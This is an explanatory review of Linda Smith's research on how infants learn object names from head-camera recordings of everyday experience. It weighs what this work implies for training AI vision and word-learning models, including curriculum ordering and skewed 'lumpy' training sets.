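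An object that dominates the infant's view can also mislead the infant. In *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* (2025), an eye-tracking study that used scenes filmed from a child's position, infants attended to few of the objects in view. This helps them learn a name when the named object is large and central. If a different object is large and central, the infant may link the name to that object instead, and will then need later scenes to correct the mistake. Holding and looking therefore reduce the number of candidates that a cross-situational learner has to track, but the infant still needs to learn across scenes.

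Yu is now at the University of Texas at Austin, where his laboratory is a furnished apartment with nearly 30 cameras in its walls and ceiling. Parents and children wear eye trackers there, which makes up for the main weakness of the head camera, but only in a place that researchers have equipped. In a recent experiment that Oppenheimer describes, parents read picture books to their toddlers. The toddlers' pointing did more than their parents' to focus attention and reduce uncertainty about what words meant. This fits the earlier results with held toys, since in both cases the child chose the object.

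Younger infants have much less control over what they see. Caitlin Fausey, Swapnaa Jayaraman and Smith studied how infants' views change with age in *From Faces to Hands* (2016), using 143 hours of head-camera video from 34 infants aged between one month and two years. The infants' views contained many faces in the early months, then fewer faces and more hands as they got older. At every age, the hands were mostly touching objects. A likely reason for the change is that a baby who can't yet sit up depends on other people to bring things into view, and often sees the people themselves. Once she can sit steadily, her hands are free and there are toys in front of her.

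Learning to move changes the view again. Kari Kretch, John Franchak and Karen Adolph (2014) recorded 13-month-olds as some crawled along a path and others walked. The crawlers saw more floor and less of the walls, and had to crane their necks or sit up to see a parent or a toy higher up. The walkers could look straight ahead at their parents. Because the infants were all the same age, posture explains the difference better than age does. For Smith, this result and the standing infants in the A-not-B task both show that a change in the body can change what an infant does and learns. These bodily changes also put infants' experiences in a certain order, with people's faces early on and objects in use later.

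### Seen often, named rarely

Infants recognise some common nouns before they can walk or talk, and long before they play as the 18-month-olds did. Clerkin and Smith wanted to know what experience infants could be learning these first names from. Fourteen infants aged 7 to 11 months wore head cameras at home, for 67 hours in total. Their parents didn't know the researchers were interested in words or meals. Clerkin and Smith selected 87 mealtimes from the recordings, about 16 hours of video, because infants eat several times a day and many of their first words are for things at the table.

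Coders listed the most obvious objects in one image from every five seconds of video, and transcribed all speech near the infant. The analysis covered 40 kinds of object with names that infants typically understand by 18 months, selected because infants in the recordings had often seen the object or often heard its name. The things they saw most were not the things that people named most. Averaged over the 40 categories, the results were:

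| What happened at least once | Share of mealtimes |
|---|---|
| The object was in view | 45% |
| Someone said its name | 7% |
| Both | 5% |

At these rates, over 200 mealtimes, or roughly 40 days, an infant would see a typical object at 90 meals, hear its name at 14, and do both at only 10. The gap was wider for the ten objects most often in view, which infants saw at 83% of mealtimes and heard named at 8%. But when someone named an object, it was in view at some point during the same meal 74% of the time. At meals where infants both saw an object and heard its name, on average it was in view for about three minutes and people named it 3.4 times.

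These numbers are a problem for both sides of the earlier argument. Whether infants accumulate associations or test guesses, they need to remember what happened the last time they heard the word, and for most words that may be many meals ago. Infants' memory for single events is probably poor, because the hippocampus, the part of the brain that can store an event after one experience, is still immature. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, can also form lasting memories, but researchers had thought it needed many repetitions.

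More recent work on memory suggests an exception, in which the neocortex can learn a new association from one or a few experiences if half of it is already familiar and is active in memory when the other half arrives. Clerkin and Smith propose that infants learn names this way. Over weeks of meals, an infant builds a solid memory of what cups look like without anyone naming them. When someone later says "cup" at a meal where there is a cup, that memory is active and the infant quickly links the name to it. In Medical Xpress' *New insights on infant word learning reported in study* (2022), Smith said the older assumption that names and objects must occur together "is not wrong", but that researchers also needed to look at the rest of the infant's environment.

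The first half of the proposal has good support, since infants only a few months old can learn visual categories just by looking. Those with a dog at home, for example, are better at telling new dogs and other animals apart. The second half is less certain. Clerkin and Smith measured what infants saw and heard, but not which words each infant knew, so their recordings can't show that the mechanism operates. Other studies have found that children learn a name faster and remember it longer if they are already familiar with the object, but those children were over a year old.

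Bananas are a difficult case for the theory because infants rarely saw them or heard the word in the recordings, yet infants of this age look at a picture of a banana when they hear its name. Clerkin and Smith suggest that infants might learn the word elsewhere or need less visual experience for it, but the explanation they find most interesting is that the familiar memory is one of taste, smell and feel. This is plausible for food, but it makes the theory harder to test because a head camera can't record how familiar something tastes.

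The 74% figure comes from a generous count, which treated an object and its name as occurring together if both came up at any time during a meal, even ten minutes apart. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, applied a much stricter test to far more video, 325 hours from 19 children aged 5 to 36 months. They used CLIP, an AI model trained to match images with captions, to score how well each utterance fitted what was in the child's view at that moment. People's judgments broadly agreed with the model's scores. Only about 12.6% of utterances were a close match, with some families nearer 8% and others nearer 16%.

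These results are compatible. Tan and colleagues scored everything that anyone said, including "Hi baby" and conversations between adults, so 12.6% is not the chance that a named object is in view. Their method would also miss a cup that appeared two seconds after its name, and the model processed only the middle of each image. Still, their results support Clerkin and Smith's premise that infants seldom hear a description of what they are seeing. They also show how much the 2007 and 2008 experiments, in which the right object was always present, differed from ordinary life.

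The low match rate is a bigger problem for theories that require the name and the object to occur at the same instant than for Clerkin and Smith's, which requires only an active memory of the object. Most of the mealtimes they counted could have been useful if such a memory stays active for minutes, but far fewer if it lasts only seconds. Smith and Raz (2021), in *Discourse with few words*, had already begun to address this question with a mathematical model in which everything a parent and infant do with an object, including naming it, helps keep the memory active.

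## What infant learning implies for training AI, 2005 to 2026

An infant's experience of a few familiar objects and rarely heard names is very different from the data engineers give to machines, and Smith thinks engineers could learn from the difference. She and Michael Gasser, a computer scientist at Indiana, first set out this advice in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), which drew six lessons from babies for people building artificial agents. They argued that flexible intelligence has to develop through acting in a physical and social world.

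### Six lessons from babies

The first lesson is to use several senses at once. When a baby turns an apple in her hand, what she sees and what she feels change together, so she can use each sense to train the other without a teacher. In one experiment, parents gave 8-month-olds either transparent or opaque buckets to play with alongside their other toys. A month later, the babies tried to get a toy out of a transparent box with an opening on one side. Those who had played with transparent buckets soon found the opening, while the others failed to get the toy.

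The second lesson is to learn in stages. Babies look and listen for months before they can reach, and they reach before they crawl, so each new skill gives them new things to learn from. Smith and Gasser thought this order mattered, partly because opening kittens' eyes early disrupts their sense of smell. Some neural networks had also failed to learn a task when given all the data at once, but succeeded when given easy examples first. Critics called ordering the examples this way cheating, but Smith and Gasser answered that in real development the child's own growth puts them in order, so nobody has to arrange them.

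The third lesson is to let a learner use its body and surroundings to solve part of a problem. In one study, toddlers played with one object on the right of a table and another on the left. The experimenter then cleared the table, drew their attention to one side and said "dax". The toddlers took this to be the name of the object that had been on that side. They could link a word to an absent object through its location, without working out what the speaker had in mind.

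Smith and Gasser also advised letting machines explore, because a learner can't set out to master a task it doesn't know exists. Babies learning to reach for a toy start with different problems. Some flail and have to calm their arms, while others sit still and have to lift them. Each baby discovers both the problem and the solution by moving about and occasionally hitting the toy. Their fifth lesson is to learn among people, who build on what the baby does. One parent stretched out the word "pull" while pulling the tape from a toy tape measure, so that the sound matched the action.

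The last lesson is to learn a language. Most words sound nothing like what they refer to, and Smith and Gasser saw this as an advantage because very different names can help a child tell similar things apart. In Colunga's simulations, neural networks formed general rules like the shape bias when the names were distinct, but not when they overlapped.

### The infant's training set

Head cameras later let Smith describe the data more specifically. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) begins with a two-year-old who sees a green tractor at work and hears its name. From then on, she recognises red tractors and ride-on mowers as tractors, but not backhoes. Computer vision at the time needed many examples of each category. Smith and Slone suggested that the difference lay partly in the training set, the examples a learner learns from.

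Smith and her colleagues described infants' training sets as skewed, ordered and self-generated. In the first year, the three people an infant sees most account for about 80% of the faces in her view. Faces are in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour before three months of age, but only about six minutes by the first birthday. Toddlers then produce many of their own views by picking things up and turning them.

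Smith and Slone had some evidence that each feature helps. Chicks raised with a single moving object learned to recognise it from new angles if its appearance changed slowly and smoothly. People born with cataracts that surgeons removed at two to six months caught up on many measures of vision, but as adults they still had trouble processing faces as wholes. Toddlers whose play produced more varied views of a toy at 15 months knew more object names at 21 months. A neural network learned to recognise objects better from toddlers' head-camera images than from their parents' images of the same play. However, the cataract cases show only that early experience matters, and the vocabulary result is a correlation. Smith and Slone acknowledged that imitating how infants learn might not produce algorithms that win competitions, and that machines able to learn without an ordered curriculum were arguably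 more powerful.

Smith also co-authored Liu, Dai and colleagues' *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), a study of the order in which a learner should receive examples. They calculated which examples an ideal teacher who knew everything about the learner would choose next. With images from an infant playing with toys, the teacher chose long runs of the same object, similar to those in the infant's actual experience. A simulated learner that received similar runs learned significantly faster than one that received images at random.

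Smith was more confident in public. *What Do Babies Have That Computers Don't?*, the Association for Psychological Science's report on her 2018 award address, describes her as confident that machines may learn categories from one example if people simply feed them images from infants' head cameras.

In April 2022, Smith gave a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) summarises her argument for self-generated learning, in which what a learner does now determines what it can learn from next. An audience member asked what would happen if AI systems were given infants' data instead of random examples. Smith said that researchers had tried this and that it helped, but that learning from such data is different from being able to generate useful data for oneself. A child turns a cup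 over because of what she does or doesn't yet know about it, so a machine that learns from the recording gets the views that suited the child, which may not be the ones it needs.

### The 2023 ordering experiment

*Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the order of infants' experience would help a machine learn. Smith was one of its five authors. The study used head-camera video from infants aged 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months, about 40 hours from each group. Its main model learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of short clips.

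Training had three stages, each using 1.45 million frames. One version of the model received the youngest infants' video first and the oldest infants' last, and another received the same age groups in reverse order. A third received a mixture of ages throughout. The researchers then tested whether a simple classifier, using what each version had learned, could recognise human actions in other videos or tell how a toy was moving.

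The developmental order gave the best results on all three sets of test videos, and the reverse order gave the worst. Both orders used video from the same three age groups, so the difference came from the order. Starting with the youngest infants mattered most. After the first stage alone, training on their video gave better results than training on video from the oldest infants, from adults or from a mixture of ages.

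The youngest infants' views change slowly and contain few edges. To remove those differences, the researchers selected frames in which edges took up about 6% of the image, used single frames instead of clips, or did both. All of these changes greatly narrowed the gap between the two orders. This suggests that an engineer might get much of the benefit by starting with any slow, simple video, whether or not it came from a baby. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, by another group, fits this idea. It reports that models recognised objects and judged depth better when an infant-like visual progression came before standard training.

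Two other learning methods also did better with the developmental order, though the effect was smaller. Each condition had only three runs. The order mattered less as training went on, so the experiment supports using the developmental order when training is short but gives AI developers less reason to expect a benefit in very long runs.

Smith described this kind of experiment in a 2024 episode of the Santa Fe Institute podcast *Nature of Intelligence* (Ep. 4). She correctly said that the developmental order beat the reverse and random orders, but her other details don't match the 2023 paper. She mentioned 400 million images covering birth to 12 months. In the paper, the infants were at least two months old, and the three stages used about 4.4 million frames in total. Even the full 500-hour collection the videos came from would contain only about 54 million frames at the same frame rate.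 She may have had another set of images in mind. She also left out the finding that order matters less with longer training.

### A few objects seen many times

In a different experiment, Smith and David Crandall studied the skew in infants' experience. Crandall, a computer scientist at Indiana, had also worked with her on the comparisons of toddlers' and parents' images. The experiment grew out of a diary in which the psychologist Carolyn Mervis recorded what her one-year-old son saw and heard. Most of his experience of "ducks" came from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. This was puzzling because researchers generally expect a learner to generalise better from many varied examples, yet infants recognise new members of familiar categories before their first birthday.

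For *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues returned to the recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants and identified every individual bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window in 11,549 images. On average, an infant's most common object in a category made up 48% of that category's appearances, and the top three made up 78%. But the same cup can look very different when it is upside down, half hidden or in the dishwasher.

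To measure this variety, the researchers compared the colours of whole images and linked the most similar pairs within each category. The links formed a pattern they called "lumpy", with tight clusters of similar images and fewer links between clusters. Only 20% of images had no link to any other, while the figure was 26% to 50% in three kinds of artificial network they built for comparison.

They then made small training sets with and without this pattern. Some used computer-generated views of six categories, such as cars and chairs, with six objects per category. In the lumpy set, one object supplied 35% of its category's images, compared with about 17% for each object in the uniform set. Other training sets used photographs of animals' faces, again in six categories. The uniform set had one picture each of 250 different animals per category, while the lumpy set had extra pictures of one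 animal.

| | Computer-generated objects | Animal faces |
|---|---|---|
| Training images in each set | 3,600 | 1,500 |
| Lumpy set | One object supplies 35% of a category | One animal per category has extra pictures, including mirror images |
| Uniform set | Six objects supply about 17% each | 250 animals supply one picture each |
| Test | Two new objects per category | New animals |

Three image-recognition models were trained from scratch on these sets. Two were convolutional networks of different sizes, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which build up an image from small local patterns. The third was TinyViT, a small vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other. All three generalised better from the lumpy set, with both kinds of image. Ramirez and colleagues put the average advantage at 3.83, presumably in percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 4.8).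 They called it small but meaningful because it appeared in every case and because the uniform set should have worked better.

The result for computer-generated objects is more convincing than the one for animal faces. Only the lumpy set of animal faces included mirror images, and adding altered copies of images is already known to help models generalise. That set also averaged about 190 different animals per category, far more than the number of cups an infant is likely to see. But the objects set was also less skewed than most infants' experience. The researchers based its 35% on the infant who contributed the most data, while the average across infants was 48%.

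Ramirez and colleagues also noted that they could not separate the effect of seeing one object often from the effect of seeing it in many ways. The benefit might come from some other property that accompanies lumpiness, and they did not know how much the backgrounds contributed. The models received a correct label with every image, whereas infants have other sources of information and may learn differently. Nobody has yet changed what infants see and tested whether a lumpy set helps them generalise.

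### Is data the main weakness?

In the 2024 podcast, Smith went further than these experiments do. She called training data the "biggest fail point" of current AI and objected to collecting everything on the web, asking, "Would you educate your kid by scraping off the web?" In her view, evolution has in effect selected the data children learn from. She wanted machines to learn through several senses, in real time, and from the world itself instead of other people's descriptions of it. She also argued that acting matters because the brain that learns also generates the data.

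Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, was more cautious in the same episode. He agreed that children learn from far less language than machines do, estimating that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, while recent language models had learned from more than 10 trillion. But his laboratory had found that vision models improved slowly when they learned from video of children's everyday experience. A child may play with the same truck every day and know only one dog, and a model trained on the recordings then fails to recognise other dogs. Frank thought the models might need a body, other people or concepts that babies are born with.

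Head-camera video from children is still enough for a machine to learn some words. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used about 500 hours of recordings from three children aged 6 to 32 months, training separate models on each child's data. The models learned to match video frames with what people were saying, a modern version of cross-situational learning. The part of each model that processed images had also learned only from that child's video. Models for all three children learned to match words with objects, which addressed the concern that an earlier success with one child was a fluke. But the main test was to choose the right picture from four, which is much easier than naming things in a crowded room.

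Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) repeated this approach in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, using 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They kept the word-learning method the same and varied the data used to train the model's vision. With vision trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, the best model picked the right one of four pictures 81.6% of the time. Models with vision trained only on the children's video did far worse, however much data the researchers used for word learning. These models also did worse when the test pictures came from children's own video, so the use of internet photographs in the test does not fully explain the gap.

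This is strong evidence against Smith's 2018 expectation that feeding infants' images to machines might be enough. It does not contradict the experiment with lumpy sets, because Ramirez and colleagues compared two training sets of the same small size. Repeated views of one object may help at that size even if a vast and varied collection works better than both.

Frank's result also tests only part of what Smith proposed. His word-learning models received the video in random order, and his group's recordings begin at about six months, according to the Santa Fe Institute. The recordings therefore miss the early months that were most useful in the ordering experiment. The models also had no control over which views they received. Smith's 2022 distinction allows for this kind of failure, but it also makes her view harder to test, because she could attribute any poor result from recorded data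 to the missing activity. A fairer test would compare a machine that chooses its own views with an identical machine that learns from a recording of them.

Frank and his colleagues did find one pattern that fits Smith's account. Children know few of the tested words at their first birthday, then learn them very quickly, while the models improve more gradually. Smith's work on the shape bias had suggested that slow early learning teaches children how to learn later names faster.

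The success of AI systems trained mostly on web-scale data is a bigger problem for her broader claim. Her 2023 talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, called young humans "much smarter than current AI" in its title, as AIhub reported in *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024). In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the aid of an AI model, which AIhub also covered. Such systems became very capable without a baby's body or an infant's sequence of experiences. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. This is partly like self-generated learning, but it usually comes after the model has learned from a great deal of human-made data.

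Smith's argument is stronger when it concerns how much data a learner needs, or how machines learn to see. Frank estimates that children learn from a tiny fraction of the language that models are trained on. His 2026 experiment also supports her point that visual training data matters, since the same word-learning method did well or badly depending on which images were used to train the model's vision. But the images that worked best came from the internet, and his results give little reason to think that recordings from infants could replace them. The ordering experiment suggests a more modest use for such recordings, as a starting point before a model learns from a larger collection.
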